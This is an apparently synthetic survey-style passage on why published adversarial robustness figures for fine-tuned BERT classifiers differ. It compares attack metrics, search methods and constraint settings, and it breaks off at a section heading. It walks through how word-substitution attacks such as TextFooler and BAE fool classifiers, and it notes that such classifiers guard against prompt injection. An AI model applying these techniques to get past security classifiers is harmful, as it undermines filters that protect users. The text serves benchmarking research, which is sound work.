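# Why reported adversarial robustness of fine-tuned BERT models differs across studies, and what a shared benchmark would need to fix

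## What a robustness figure for a BERT classifier measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. For text classifiers, researchers usually report it as the percentage of test texts that the model still classifies correctly after a program has reworded them. They usually test BERT, a language model that Jacob Devlin and colleagues at Google introduced in 2018. Published figures for BERT range from below 7% to above 80%, and on a single news dataset from 12.5% to about 81%.

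### Fine-tuned BERT classifiers

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is an encoder. It turns text into vectors (lists of numbers that represent each piece of the text in its context) and does not write text as a chatbot does. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the two exercises used to train it. In one, some of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in a passage were hidden, usually 15%, and the model had to recover them from the words on both sides. In the other, it had to predict whether one segment of text followed another. The standard version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

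To turn the pretrained network into a classifier, a developer adds a small output layer, the classification head, and trains the whole network again on labelled examples of the task. The head works from the vector of a special marker at the start of every input. This second round of training, called fine-tuning, is short. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, allowed up to four passes over the training data and typically got the best validation results within the first. The finished model scores each possible label and predicts the one with the highest score. In a table of robustness results, "BERT" therefore always means a particular fine-tuned copy, which is called the victim model when it is attacked.

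Such classifiers are still in wide use. Valdes Gonzalez compared BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, with prompted large language models (GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5) on four standard classification tasks. The smaller models did as well or better, with cost and latency one to two orders of magnitude lower, and a company can run them on its own machines. Download counts, though only a loose proxy for use, also suggest that these classifiers remain popular. Text encoders made up more than 45% of Hugging Face downloads from the 50 most downloaded publishers, according to *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), and BERT made up 64% of downloads of Google's models.

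Some of these classifiers are now used for security. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) evaluates popular detectors for prompt injection (text planted to hijack a language model's instructions), many of which are fine-tuned versions of DeBERTa and ModernBERT, two later encoders in the BERT family. People write prompt injections to get past filters, so robustness matters more than clean test accuracy for these models.

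### Adversarial examples in text

The idea of an adversarial example comes from image recognition. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, attacked a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.63% accuracy. Each pixel had a brightness between 0 and 1, and the attack could shift it by no more than a fixed limit, called the budget. A one-step attack reduced accuracy to 97.67% at a budget of 0.02, 60.20% at 0.15 and 1.72% at 0.30. A stronger attack of 20 steps reduced it to 32.47% at 0.15. The result therefore depends on the attack and its budget even for images, but the budget is one number on a shared scale, and at the low end a person may not see the change.

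Text has no agreed unit for measuring how far a replacement word is from the original. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) point out in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that an attack on text has to exchange whole characters or words, so the change is never completely invisible. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) give an example from a BERT classifier of film reviews in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*. The original sentence praised "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece of low-budget filmmaking". One attack replaced "powerful" with "short", and another replaced it with "emphatic" and made further changes.

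The usual formal definition puts a similarity score in place of the pixel limit. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, require two things of an altered text X′ made from an original X, where F is the model's prediction:

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ t

Here Sim is a function that scores the similarity of two texts, and t is the lowest score the attack may accept. Jin and colleagues ask, in words, that people give the altered text the same label as the original, find the same meaning in it, and find it natural to read, but the formula uses a computed score in place of all three human judgments.

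For judging a model, an adversarial example is valid if it fools the model while people still give the text its original label. Stricter definitions also require the text to keep its original meaning. In the film review, most readers would probably still take "a short, naturally dramatic piece" as mild praise, but the sentence has lost the reviewer's main compliment, so whether it counts against BERT depends on the definition.

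### The four parts of an attack

Hauser and colleagues describe attacks by their search method, candidate set and constraints. The attacker's goal is a fourth part, and a researcher can change any of the four without changing the others. TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, is a useful example because many later papers use it.

The attack is untargeted, meaning that it succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack would aim for one particular wrong label, though the two are the same when there are only two labels. The candidate set for a word is its 50 nearest neighbours among counter-fitted embeddings, which are word vectors adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. BAE, a 2020 attack by Siddhant Garg and Goutham Ramakrishnan, instead uses BERT itself, which was originally trained to fill gaps in text, and takes the words it ranks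 highest for the position. That explains the replacement of "powerful" with "short", since both words fit the gap and gap-filling doesn't require a synonym.

Constraints then remove some candidate words. TextFooler keeps a word only if it has the same part of speech as the word it replaces and leaves the sentence similar enough to the original. It measures similarity with the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns each text into a single vector, and compares the vectors.

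The search method does the rest. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. In symbols, the importance of word w is

I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X without w)

where F_Y is the model's score for the correct label Y. (If the deletion alone changes the prediction, the formula also adds the gain in the new label's score.) The program ranks the words by importance, drops function words such as "the", and starts from the top. At each position it tries every remaining candidate. If one or more of them flips the prediction, it keeps the one with the highest USE similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves to the next word. If the words run out first, the attack has failed, and the text counts as one the model withstood.

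These steps assume that the attacker has a certain kind of access, an assumption security researchers call a threat model. TextFooler's attacker does not know the victim model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can make any number of queries, each of which submits a text and returns the prediction and confidence scores. The ranking step depends on those scores.

Without a search for edits that fool the model, little of an attack remains. Hummel and colleagues also fine-tuned a DistilBERT spam filter and tried a short fixed series of edits on a few spam messages: digits for letters ("netw0rk cust0mer"), stray spaces, and a polite closing phrase. None of the messages changed from spam to legitimate. They rightly present this as a controlled check rather than a full attack, since the procedure did not adapt the edits to the model.

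The same caution applies, less strongly, to every figure in this field. A failed attack means only that one search found nothing within its limits, and a better search might have succeeded on the same text. If every altered text were valid, the measured accuracy would be an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best possible attack under the same rules. Invalid texts lower the measured accuracy, because they add errors that a person might not call errors.

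### The datasets

Most published results come from a small group of English datasets. For the first five below, the model classifies the topic or sentiment of a single text. The last two are entailment tasks, in which the model predicts whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither.

- AG News: news items of about 43 words on average, in four topics (world, sports, business, science and technology).
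- IMDB: whole film reviews, positive or negative, about 215 words long.
- Yelp: customer reviews of about 152 words; one or two stars count as negative, four or five as positive.
- MR: single sentences from film reviews, positive or negative, about 20 words long.
- SST-2: phrases and short sentences from film reviews, positive or negative.
- SNLI: 570,000 sentence pairs that derive from image captions.
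- MNLI (also MultiNLI): 433,000 sentence pairs from several genres, including fiction, transcribed speech and government reports.

Jin and colleagues also used a Fake News dataset from the competition site Kaggle. The model must classify the articles, which average 885 words, as real or fake.

### Three metrics and their conversion

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test texts that the model classifies correctly. After-attack accuracy, also called accuracy under attack or robust accuracy, is the share it still classifies correctly after the attack has tried to change each one. Attack success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack finds a version that changes the model's prediction. Researchers normally attack only the texts that the model first classified correctly, since the model already misclassifies the rest.

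That convention links the three. If a model has clean accuracy c and the attack succeeds on a share s of the correctly classified texts, a share 1 − s of them survives, and so

after-attack accuracy ≈ c × (1 − s)

Jin and colleagues report that their attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%. They attacked 1,000 randomly chosen test texts, so BERT classified about 942 correctly before the attack and 125 after it. The attack flipped about 817 of the 942, a success rate of about 87%.

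The relation is approximate ("≈") because papers often measure clean accuracy on the full test set but run the attack on a sample, because it is slow. The error is usually small. For example, Jin and colleagues' BERT scored 92.2% on the standard IMDB test set and 90.9% on the texts they attacked. The success rate is 85.2% using the first figure and 85.0% using the second.

The choice of denominator can change the reported success rate more, even when the model and attack are the same. In the same study, BERT's accuracy on MR is 86.0% before the attack and 11.5% after. On 1,000 sentences, that means 860 correct before and 115 after, so the attack flipped 745. Dividing 745 by the 860 sentences BERT originally classified correctly gives a success rate of 86.6%, while dividing by all 1,000 gives 74.5%. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 140 BERT got wrong from the start,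 gives 88.5%.

A paper's wording does not always make clear which robustness figure it reports. Jin and colleagues write that they divide wrong predictions by the total number of adversarial examples, which sounds like a count of all errors, but their figures fit the usual success rate, the drop in accuracy divided by the original accuracy. For InferSent, an older model whose accuracy on SNLI fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, they report a success rate of 95.8%, which matches the usual definition; counting all errors would give 96.5%. Labels also vary. Singh and colleagues call the figure after the attack "accuracy" and the clean one "original accuracy", so a reader who skims their tables could mistake a robustness result for an ordinary test score.

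The metrics also measure different things. Under TextFooler, BERT's after-attack accuracy is one percentage point lower on MR than on AG News, even though the attack's success rate is the same to within a tenth of a point, because the MR classifier started from a lower clean accuracy. After-attack accuracy better indicates how many answers a user could still trust, while the success rate isolates the attack's effect.

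### Two verdicts on the same model

The results that made BERT's weakness well known are those of Jin and colleagues. For their five classification datasets, with the success rate worked out from the two accuracies, they are:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Attack success rate (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0 | 11.5 | 86.6 | 16.7 | 166 |
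| IMDB | 90.9 | 13.6 | 85.0 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp | 97.0 | 6.6 | 93.2 | 13.9 | 827 |
| AG News | 94.2 | 12.5 | 86.7 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake News | 97.8 | 19.3 | 80.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |

The entailment tasks went much the same way: 89.4% to 4.0% on SNLI, and 85.1% to 9.6% on the main version of MNLI.

These are very low numbers, though BERT was the most robust of the three classifiers in the study. The other two, a convolutional and a recurrent network, scored lower on all five classification datasets, and on IMDB they fell to 0.0% and 0.3%. The attack changed about one word in sixteen on IMDB but more than one in five on AG News, where many of the altered items must have looked heavily rewritten.

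The 19.3% in the Fake News row also averages over two kinds of attack that differ in difficulty. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the model call a real article fake and much harder to make it call a fake one real. Someone trying to pass off fake news cares only about the second kind, and for that purpose 19.3% probably understates how well the classifier held up.

Two years later, Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base on AG News and reached a clean accuracy of 94.57%, within half a point of the earlier model. They ran BAE on 1,000 test texts, and it succeeded on 14.27% of those it attempted. Accuracy after the attack therefore works out to 0.9457 × (1 − 0.1427), or about 81%, compared with the 12.5% that Jin and colleagues reported.

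"Is BERT Really Robust?" and "BERT is Robust!" both show that attacks can flip BERT's predictions, but they disagree about what a flip proves. The second paper's model was not much more robust, if at all, since TextFooler succeeded on 85% of the texts it attacked there too. In that paper, Hauser and colleagues argue that nearly all the successful attacks they examined changed the meaning of the text, and that their success is poor evidence against the model.

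More than one laboratory has found a high figure for BAE. Singh and colleagues ran the attack on another BERT classifier for AG News, a ready-made model from the open-source attack library TextAttack. Accuracy fell from 95.14% to 81.55%, which means the attack flipped 14.3% of the classifier's correct answers. On MR, a dataset of film-review sentences, BAE cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 84.24% to 36.49%, flipping more than half of its correct answers. The choice of attack therefore cannot explain the whole spread either.

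## How the choice of attack changes the result

On the same fine-tuned BERT model and the same sample of AG News texts, the attack success rate can be 14% or 85%, depending on which program rewrites the texts. Most of these programs follow the same basic steps as TextFooler, so tracing how TextFooler rewrites a single review makes it easier to see what the others do differently.

### TextFooler on one film review

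Jin and colleagues print a negative review from MR and TextFooler's altered version of it. The original reads "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality". TextFooler changes "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", and the classifier then labels the review positive. The attacked model was a recurrent network, but TextFooler runs the same way on BERT. In the steps below, the review and the three replacements are real, but the confidence scores and the order of the words are made up to show the arithmetic.

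1. The program submits the whole review and gets back a confidence of 0.96 in "negative". It then deletes each of the 12 words in turn and submits what remains. Without "contrived" the confidence is 0.70, so that word scores 0.26. "Totally" scores 0.12 and "situations" 0.08. The program discards the function words ("the", "in", "are", "from") and ranks the other eight.
2. Starting with "contrived", it looks up the 50 nearest words among the counter-fitted embeddings. "Engineered" is one of them.
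3. It removes candidates that are not adjectives, and candidates that pull the sentence's USE vector too far from the original. Suppose 12 remain.
4. It submits the review 12 times, once with each candidate. None changes the label, so it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most: "engineered", at 0.79.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for "totally", now working on the altered review, and "fully" brings the confidence to 0.63. At "situations", the candidate "circumstances" brings it to 0.45. The label flips and the program stops.

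TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words and the rest to try candidate replacements. MR sentences average 20 words, and TextFooler made 166 queries per sentence against BERT, so about seven in eight queries tested candidates.

The procedure takes little compute because it scores the words only once, on the original text, and never undoes a replacement. It can therefore miss two replacements that change the predicted label only when made together, if another candidate scored better at the first position.

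### Where other attacks get their replacements

| Attack | Candidates | Search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest counter-fitted embeddings | Rank words by deletion, then replace greedily |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | Rank words by importance and by their best synonym's effect, then replace greedily |
| BERT-Attack | BERT's top predictions with the word visible | Rank words by masking, then replace greedily |
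| BAE | BERT's top predictions with the word hidden | Rank words by deletion, then replace greedily |
| DeepWordBug | Misspellings | Rank words, then misspell greedily |
| TextBugger | Misspellings and similar words | Rank words, then change greedily |
| Genetic attack | Counter-fitted embeddings | Breed a population of altered texts |
| Particle-swarm attack | HowNet words with the same meaning labels | Move a population of altered texts towards the best ones |

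PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency; Shuhuai Ren and colleagues, 2019) takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. WordNet has no synonyms for many words, especially proper names. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the source matters with a sentence about a pie dish. WordNet had no synonym for "pie", while its embedding neighbours included "tart" and "pizza", but also "shoemaker". The paper's particle-swarm attack uses HowNet, a database that labels each sense of a word with basic units of meaning. The attack treats two words as interchangeable if a sense of one has the same labels as a sense of the other. HowNet gave more than 60 candidates for "pie", among them "cake" and "popcorn". Across SST-2, it gave about 11 candidates per word, while the other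 two sources each gave about three.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) describes one of two attacks that use BERT's ability to predict missing words against fine-tuned BERT models. The attack masks a word before BERT predicts replacements. It applies a part-of-speech check and a Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) similarity check, which is meant to reject replacements such as "bad" for "good". BAE can also insert a new word beside an existing one, or combine insertion with replacement.

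BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible when BERT predicts replacements, instead of hiding it. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) argues that if "cat" is hidden in "I like the cat", BERT has no way to prefer "cat" to "dog", whereas if the word is visible, BERT's predictions stay closer to the original. Leaving words visible also saves time, because one pass of BERT over the text gives candidates for every position. When BERT's vocabulary splits a word into fragments, BERT-Attack combines predictions for the fragments and keeps the most plausible combinations. The attack was weaker when it skipped such words, reducing BERT's accuracy on Yelp to 7.1% instead of 5.1%.

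DeepWordBug and TextBugger, both from 2018, rely on misspellings. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on text classifiers, includes the example "the acting is amateurish", which a classifier labelled negative with 63.7% confidence. After DeepWordBug changed the last word to "aateurish", the classifier labelled the sentence positive with 91.2% confidence. A reader recognizes the intended word at once, but BERT splits an unfamiliar string into fragments that may carry little of the original word's meaning.

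### Other ways of searching

Unlike TextFooler, PWWS tries every synonym of every word before it ranks the words. It multiplies each word's importance by the effect of that word's best synonym, so an important word moves down the list if its synonyms all have little effect.

The genetic attack, which Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues introduced in 2018, keeps a set of altered versions of a text, usually 60. In each round it picks pairs of versions, favouring those that have already lowered the model's confidence, and builds a new version by taking each word from one parent or the other. It then changes one more word and repeats for up to 20 rounds. Particle-swarm search also keeps 60 versions. It tends to update each one by copying words from the best version in that one's own history and from the best version found by the whole group. It also replaces words at random occasionally so that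 the group does not converge too early. Both searches can find combinations that a one-word-at-a-time procedure misses, but they need many more queries.

All of these attacks need only the model's outputs, while a white-box attack also uses its parameters. HotFlip, the best-known early white-box attack on text, computes the gradient of the model's error once to estimate how much each possible character swap would increase that error. The estimate is imprecise because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and swapping characters is a discrete jump.

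Access to gradients helps an attack less than one might expect. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared attacks that rank words by gradient with black-box attacks that rank them by the effect of deleting or blanking out each word. The black-box rankings did as well as the gradient or better in 12 of 15 comparisons. Ranking by gradient needed fewer queries, for example 14 per success instead of 29 on the MR dataset with replacement candidates drawn from word embeddings. The paper tested gradients only for choosing which words to replace, so a white-box attack that also used them to choose the replacements might do better.

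### Four attacks on one model

Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE on the same fine-tuned copies of BERT-base, using 1,000 random test texts from AG News and 1,000 from Yelp (only reviews shorter than 80 words). They ran all four attacks in TextAttack, so the comparison avoids most differences in models, data and code. The after-attack accuracies below are calculated from the attacks' success rates and the models' clean accuracies, which were 94.57% on AG News and 97.31% on Yelp.

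| Attack | AG News: success (%) | AG News: accuracy after attack (%) | Yelp: success (%) | Yelp: accuracy after attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0 | 14.2 | 90.5 | 9.3 |
| PWWS | 65.0 | 33.1 | 92.2 | 7.6 |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4 | 19.5 | 93.5 | 6.4 |
| BAE | 14.3 | 81.1 | 31.5 | 66.7 |

The ranking of the attacks by strength depends on the dataset. TextFooler is the strongest on AG News but third on Yelp, while PWWS is third on AG News and second on Yelp. PWWS may do relatively badly on AG News because news items contain many names of people, companies and places, for which WordNet has no synonyms.

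BAE and BERT-Attack are at opposite ends of the Yelp results, although they take about the same number of candidates (50 and 48) from the same kind of model. They differ in several small ways, including whether BERT's input includes the original word, but the largest difference is in their constraints. In these runs, BAE accepted an altered text only if its USE similarity to the original was at least 0.936, while BERT-Attack required a similarity of only 0.2 and allowed up to 40% of the words to change.

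Hauser and colleagues added a constraint on the similarity of each replacement to the original word and left the rest of each attack unchanged. On AG News, BERT-Attack's success fell from 79% to 21%, and that of PWWS fell from 65% to 16%. This one constraint lowered BERT-Attack's success by about 59 points, nearly as much as the 65-point gap between BERT-Attack and BAE on that dataset. They did not run BERT-Attack with BAE's threshold, which would have directly tested whether the threshold explains that gap.

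BAE's own paper also shows that an attack's strength can depend on the mode in which it is run. Garg and Ramakrishnan used a lower similarity limit of 0.8 and tested several modes of BAE on one BERT classifier for MR, with a clean accuracy of 85.3%. Accuracy fell to 44.1% when BAE could only replace words, to 32.1% when it could only insert them, and to 19.2% when it could do both at the same position. TextFooler reduced accuracy to 30.7%, so BAE was clearly weaker than TextFooler when it could only replace words, but clearly stronger when it could do both. The four-attack comparison uses the version that only replaces words.

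### Separating the search from the constraints

Papers that introduce an attack often compare it with earlier ones while leaving each attack its own rules. Li and colleagues, for instance, report that BERT's accuracy on AG News fell to 10.6% under BERT-Attack, 12.5% under TextFooler and 51% under the genetic attack. The genetic attack also made by far the most queries per text (3,495, compared with 213 for BERT-Attack and 357 for TextFooler). But it required replacement words to be more similar to the originals than TextFooler did, so these results don't separate the effect of its search from the effect of its rules.

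In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) separated the effect of the search method from that of the constraints. They ran each attack's search method against one BERT classifier on 1,000 sentences from MR, once under TextFooler's original constraints and once under a much stricter set.

| Search | Success, loose constraints (%) | Queries | Success, strict constraints (%) | Queries |
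|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1 | 77 | 10.6 | 27 |
| Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 | 12.0 | 4,432 |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search outperforms TextFooler's search in both settings, the reverse of what earlier comparisons suggested. Its advantage is small, a dozen or so sentences under the strict constraints, and it needs about 42 times as many queries in the loose setting and about 160 times as many in the strict one. Tightening the constraints lowered each search's success rate by more than 80 points, so most of TextFooler's apparent superiority came from its looser constraints.

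Yoo and colleagues made the comparison with more search methods and three sources of candidates. A search is necessary because the possibilities multiply so quickly. If a text has W words and each has T possible replacements, the number of altered texts is

(T + 1)^W − 1

since each word can stay as it is or take any of its T replacements, and the unaltered text does not count. For a 20-word sentence with 10 candidates per word, that is about 7 × 10²⁰.

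Full greedy search, one of the methods they tested, tries every candidate at every position, makes the best change, and starts again on the altered text. The number of queries it needs therefore grows with the square of the text's length, while TextFooler's grows in proportion to the length. Beam search works the same way as full greedy search but keeps several of the best texts from each round, eight in these tests. The table shows success rates on BERT for 500 sentences from MR, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. All searches in a column used the same candidates and constraints.

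| Search | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 17.6 (12) | 53.4 (24) | 48.8 (49) |
| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | 17.0 (29) | 54.0 (40) | 53.6 (59) |
| Ranking as in PWWS | 21.0 (41) | 58.2 (71) | 73.6 (205) |
| Full greedy | 20.6 (35) | 59.4 (69) | 78.6 (214) |
| Beam, eight texts | 21.8 (175) | 65.8 (303) | 81.2 (632) |
| Genetic | 21.8 (516) | 65.6 (1,063) | 80.0 (1,670) |
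| Particle swarm | 21.8 (2,413) | 65.4 (2,078) | 82.4 (2,039) |

With embedding neighbours, the best and worst searches are less than five points apart. With HowNet they are more than 33 points apart, and TextFooler's search succeeds only about two thirds as often as particle swarm. This suggests that the experiment by Morris and colleagues understates how much the search can matter. Zang and colleagues found a similar effect on SST-2. With HowNet candidates, the success rate against BERT was 74.8% for a greedy search and 91.2% for particle swarm. With embedding neighbours, it was 56.2% and 74.4%. Changing the search in that experiment affected the success rate about as much as changing the source of candidates.

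Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, explain why the first column varies so little. Its rules require a word similarity of at least 0.9, which leaves almost nothing to search. At that level, the average word in the embedding vocabulary has 0.72 permitted neighbours; most words have none, and the rest average 2.63. When Berger and colleagues picked one permitted neighbour at random at each position, and went through each MR sentence only once, they still fooled BERT on 11.5% of the sentences with about five queries each. That is roughly half the rate particle swarm achieved with about 2,500 queries.

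They also removed all constraints, so that any of the 50 nearest neighbours was allowed. Nearly every proper search then reached 98% to 100%, and random picks reached 68.3%. A random method that kept trying until the label flipped reached 98.7% with 16 queries, but it changed 37.5% of the words, compared with 9.2% for full greedy search, so the two methods produced very different texts despite their near-perfect scores. Berger and colleagues conclude that the standard tasks are too easy and the constraints too strict for useful research on search methods. Their result could also support the narrower conclusion that the choice of search matters little when the rules are so strict that every search scores near the bottom, or when there are no rules and every search scores near the top. The choice matters between those extremes, where published attacks usually operate.

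Two experiments seem to contradict each other on the value of ranking the words to attack. Jin and colleagues replaced TextFooler's ranking with a random choice of words and found that BERT's accuracy after the attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR, and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News. In the table above, random order barely lowers the success rate of TextFooler's search in two of the three columns. The results differ because Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words the same, while Yoo and colleagues let the random version continue through the whole sentence. So ranking mainly reduces the number of words an attack has to change. It matters more to the success rate when a limit on the whole text restricts how many changes are possible. This is probably why, on the longer Yelp reviews with HowNet candidates, random order succeeded 72.3% of the time and ranking by deletion 91.9%.

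A limit on queries can change the order of the search methods again. On Yelp and MR, Yoo and colleagues found that the ranking methods do best when the attacker has few queries, and that full greedy and beam search overtake them as the limit rises. The genetic and particle-swarm searches trail for most of the range, but with unlimited queries, particle swarm and beam search do best. Two papers could report different strongest searches for the same model and constraints if one caps queries at a few hundred and the other sets no cap.

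### Broader comparisons and a newer attack

Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attacks on three pretrained models of similar size, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with at most 500 queries per text. TextFooler was the strongest attack on SST-2, with a success rate of 94% across the three models. On IMDB its success rate was 51%, behind DeepWordBug at 74% and VIPER, which swaps letters for similar-looking characters, at 88%. An improved version of the genetic attack succeeded on 59% of SST-2 texts but on none in IMDB. This attack evolves a population of altered texts, and 500 queries allow little progress on reviews of more than 200 words. The choice of model mattered much less than the choice of attack. Over all attempts, the success rate was 63% for BERT, 66% for RoBERTa and 61% for XLNet.

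The collection includes two implementations of TextBugger, one from the TextAttack library and one from OpenAttack. On IMDB, the TextAttack version succeeded 57% of the time and the OpenAttack version 79%. The two ran on different numbers of reviews, so the comparison is not exact, but the 22-point gap suggests that the same attack can give different results when implemented in different libraries.

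Attacks have continued to improve since then. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that combines beam search with candidate replacements from RoBERTa's gap-filling predictions. It can also delete a word, or leave it unchanged if no candidate helps. Against BERT classifiers for five misinformation tasks, BeamAttack succeeded on 98% to 100% of texts in four tasks and on 80% in the fifth, rumour detection. BERT-Attack succeeded on 44% of the rumour texts and on 70% to 96% in the other tasks, and DeepWordBug never exceeded 53%. Someone who had tested the rumour classifier only with BERT-Attack would have concluded that it resisted more than half of the attempts.

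This confirms the older pattern. BeamAttack searches more widely than BERT-Attack, but it also allows deletions, and Fazla and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each dataset and victim. Any of these could explain the gain. BeamAttack also uses many queries, and on rumour detection it used about twice as many as the genetic attack. Its success is weak evidence that the altered texts keep their meaning. Human judges of a separate sample, nearly all of it from attacks on a RoBERTa model trained to resist them, found that only 7% of the altered texts kept the original meaning.

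### The worst case over several attacks

The rumour-detection result shows that a high after-attack accuracy can overstate a model's robustness. For a given set of constraints, R is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly and that no permitted alteration can make it misclassify. No attack can succeed on these texts, and an attack may miss alterations that would work on others, so its after-attack accuracy is R or higher.

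Running several attacks on the same texts gives a better estimate. If a text counts as correct only when the model withstands every attack on it, then

R ≤ accuracy against all the attacks together ≤ lowest accuracy against any one of them

Adding another attack can lower the worst-case figure or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. With an average, including a weak attack makes the model look more robust. In the comparison by Hauser and colleagues, the mean success rate of the four attacks on AG News is 61%, but it would be 76% without BAE. The worst-case figure for their model over the same four attacks is at most 14.2%, the figure for TextFooler alone. It is lower if any of the other three attacks broke texts that TextFooler could not, which cannot be determined from success rates alone.

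Garg and Ramakrishnan report the overlap between BAE's modes, so we can calculate how many sentences survive more than one mode for their BERT classifier on MR. Its accuracy was 44.1% against replacement and 32.1% against insertion. The overlaps show that between 24% and 25% of the sentences survived both, so testing with insertion alone overstated the model's robustness by about seven points. A third mode, which can either replace or insert at each position, reduced accuracy to 20.3% by itself. About 19% of the sentences survived all three modes.

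The third mode can make every edit that the other two can, yet it missed some sentences that replacement had broken (about 0.6% of the test set) and some that insertion had broken (about 1.2%). With more options at each position, the greedy search took a different path and got stuck. Giving an attack more freedom lowers R, but it does not guarantee that the attack breaks every sentence a more limited one would.

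The inequality assumes that all the attacks obey the same constraints. If they do not, the combined figure measures robustness against every text that at least one attack permits, and the most lenient attack may largely determine the result. Combining BAE with BERT-Attack, for example, would allow texts with a similarity as low as 0.2. The worst case also includes every invalid text that any of the attacks produces.

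## Limits on what the attack may change

Published attacks differ widely in how much of a text they may change and how close each replacement must stay to the original word.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, ran into this problem when they tried to compare eleven defences. Earlier papers had tested each defence against attacks with different settings, so their results could not be set side by side. Li, Xu and colleagues therefore put four limits on every attack:

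- ε, the minimum similarity between the original text and the altered one (written as t in the earlier definition of an adversarial example);
- K, the maximum number of candidates the attack may try for one word;
- ρ, the maximum share of words it may change;
- Q, the maximum number of queries to the victim model.

The share of words changed is the number of positions where the original and attacked texts differ, divided by the number of words in the text. For example, replacing 11 words in a 44-word news item gives a share of 0.25.

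The four limits make up the perturbation budget. Three of them (ε, K and ρ) determine which altered texts are permitted, while Q only determines how long the attack may search for one. A model's robustness against the best possible attack therefore depends on the first three, but its measured accuracy also depends on Q.

### Default settings of the main attacks

Several of the comparisons described so far used the TextAttack library, so many published figures depend on its default settings. The table lists these settings for five attacks. Word similarity is the cosine similarity between the counter-fitted embeddings of a word and its replacement, and sentence similarity is the similarity between two USE vectors.

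| Attack | Candidates per word (K) | Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity (ε) | Maximum share of words changed (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 | 0.5 | 0.841 angular (0.878 cosine) | none |
| PWWS | all WordNet synonyms | none | none | none |
| BERT-Attack | 48, later 8 | none | 0.2 cosine | 40% |
| BAE | 50 | none | 0.936 cosine | none |
| TextBugger | 5, plus misspellings | none | 0.8 cosine | none |

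None of the five limits the number of queries by default. The values in TextAttack's *TextBugger* closely follow the original paper, but the origins of some of the others' values are more complicated.

The clearest case is BERT-Attack, which Li, Ma and colleagues introduced in a paper that mentions a similarity threshold and a cap on the share of words changed but gives no number for either. The developers of TextAttack wrote to one of them and quoted the answers in their source code. The author explained that the 40% cap was "trivial" because most attacks need only a few changes, and that it served to save queries on very hard texts. The paper's results support this, as BERT-Attack changed 15.4% of the words on AG News and 4.4% on IMDB.

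The similarity threshold of 0.2, by contrast, was TextAttack's own choice. The author had used a threshold between 0.4 and 0.7 for datasets like IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for datasets like MNLI, and had applied it after the attack to discard finished texts that scored too low. TextAttack applies 0.2 to every dataset during the search. Its version is therefore more lenient than the original on long reviews, both because the threshold is lower and because the attack can try another word when a candidate fails, whereas a filter applied afterwards turns a success into a failure.

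TextAttack's version of BERT-Attack may be more lenient than the original in a third way. BERT's predictions for a position often include antonyms, so Li, Ma and colleagues removed antonyms from the candidates in sentiment tasks. TextAttack's list of constraints for BERT-Attack doesn't include this step. In the four-attack comparison by Hauser and colleagues, BERT-Attack had a 93.5% success rate on Yelp, and some of that success may come from replacements that reversed a review's sentiment.

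Newer TextAttack documentation also gives BERT-Attack a default of 8 candidates per word instead of 48, to keep the running time manageable. Two papers that both report "BERT-Attack, default settings" may therefore differ sixfold in the number of candidates they allowed per word.

Some rules fall outside the four limits. TextFooler leaves function words alone, and in TextAttack's version these include "not", "never", "no" and "most", so the attack cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by removing its negation. That version also never changes a word twice. Its part-of-speech check lets a noun replace a verb or a verb replace a noun. Jin and colleagues report an error of this kind in their own results, where "A man with headphones is biking" became "A man with headphones is motorcycle".

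### Varying K and ρ

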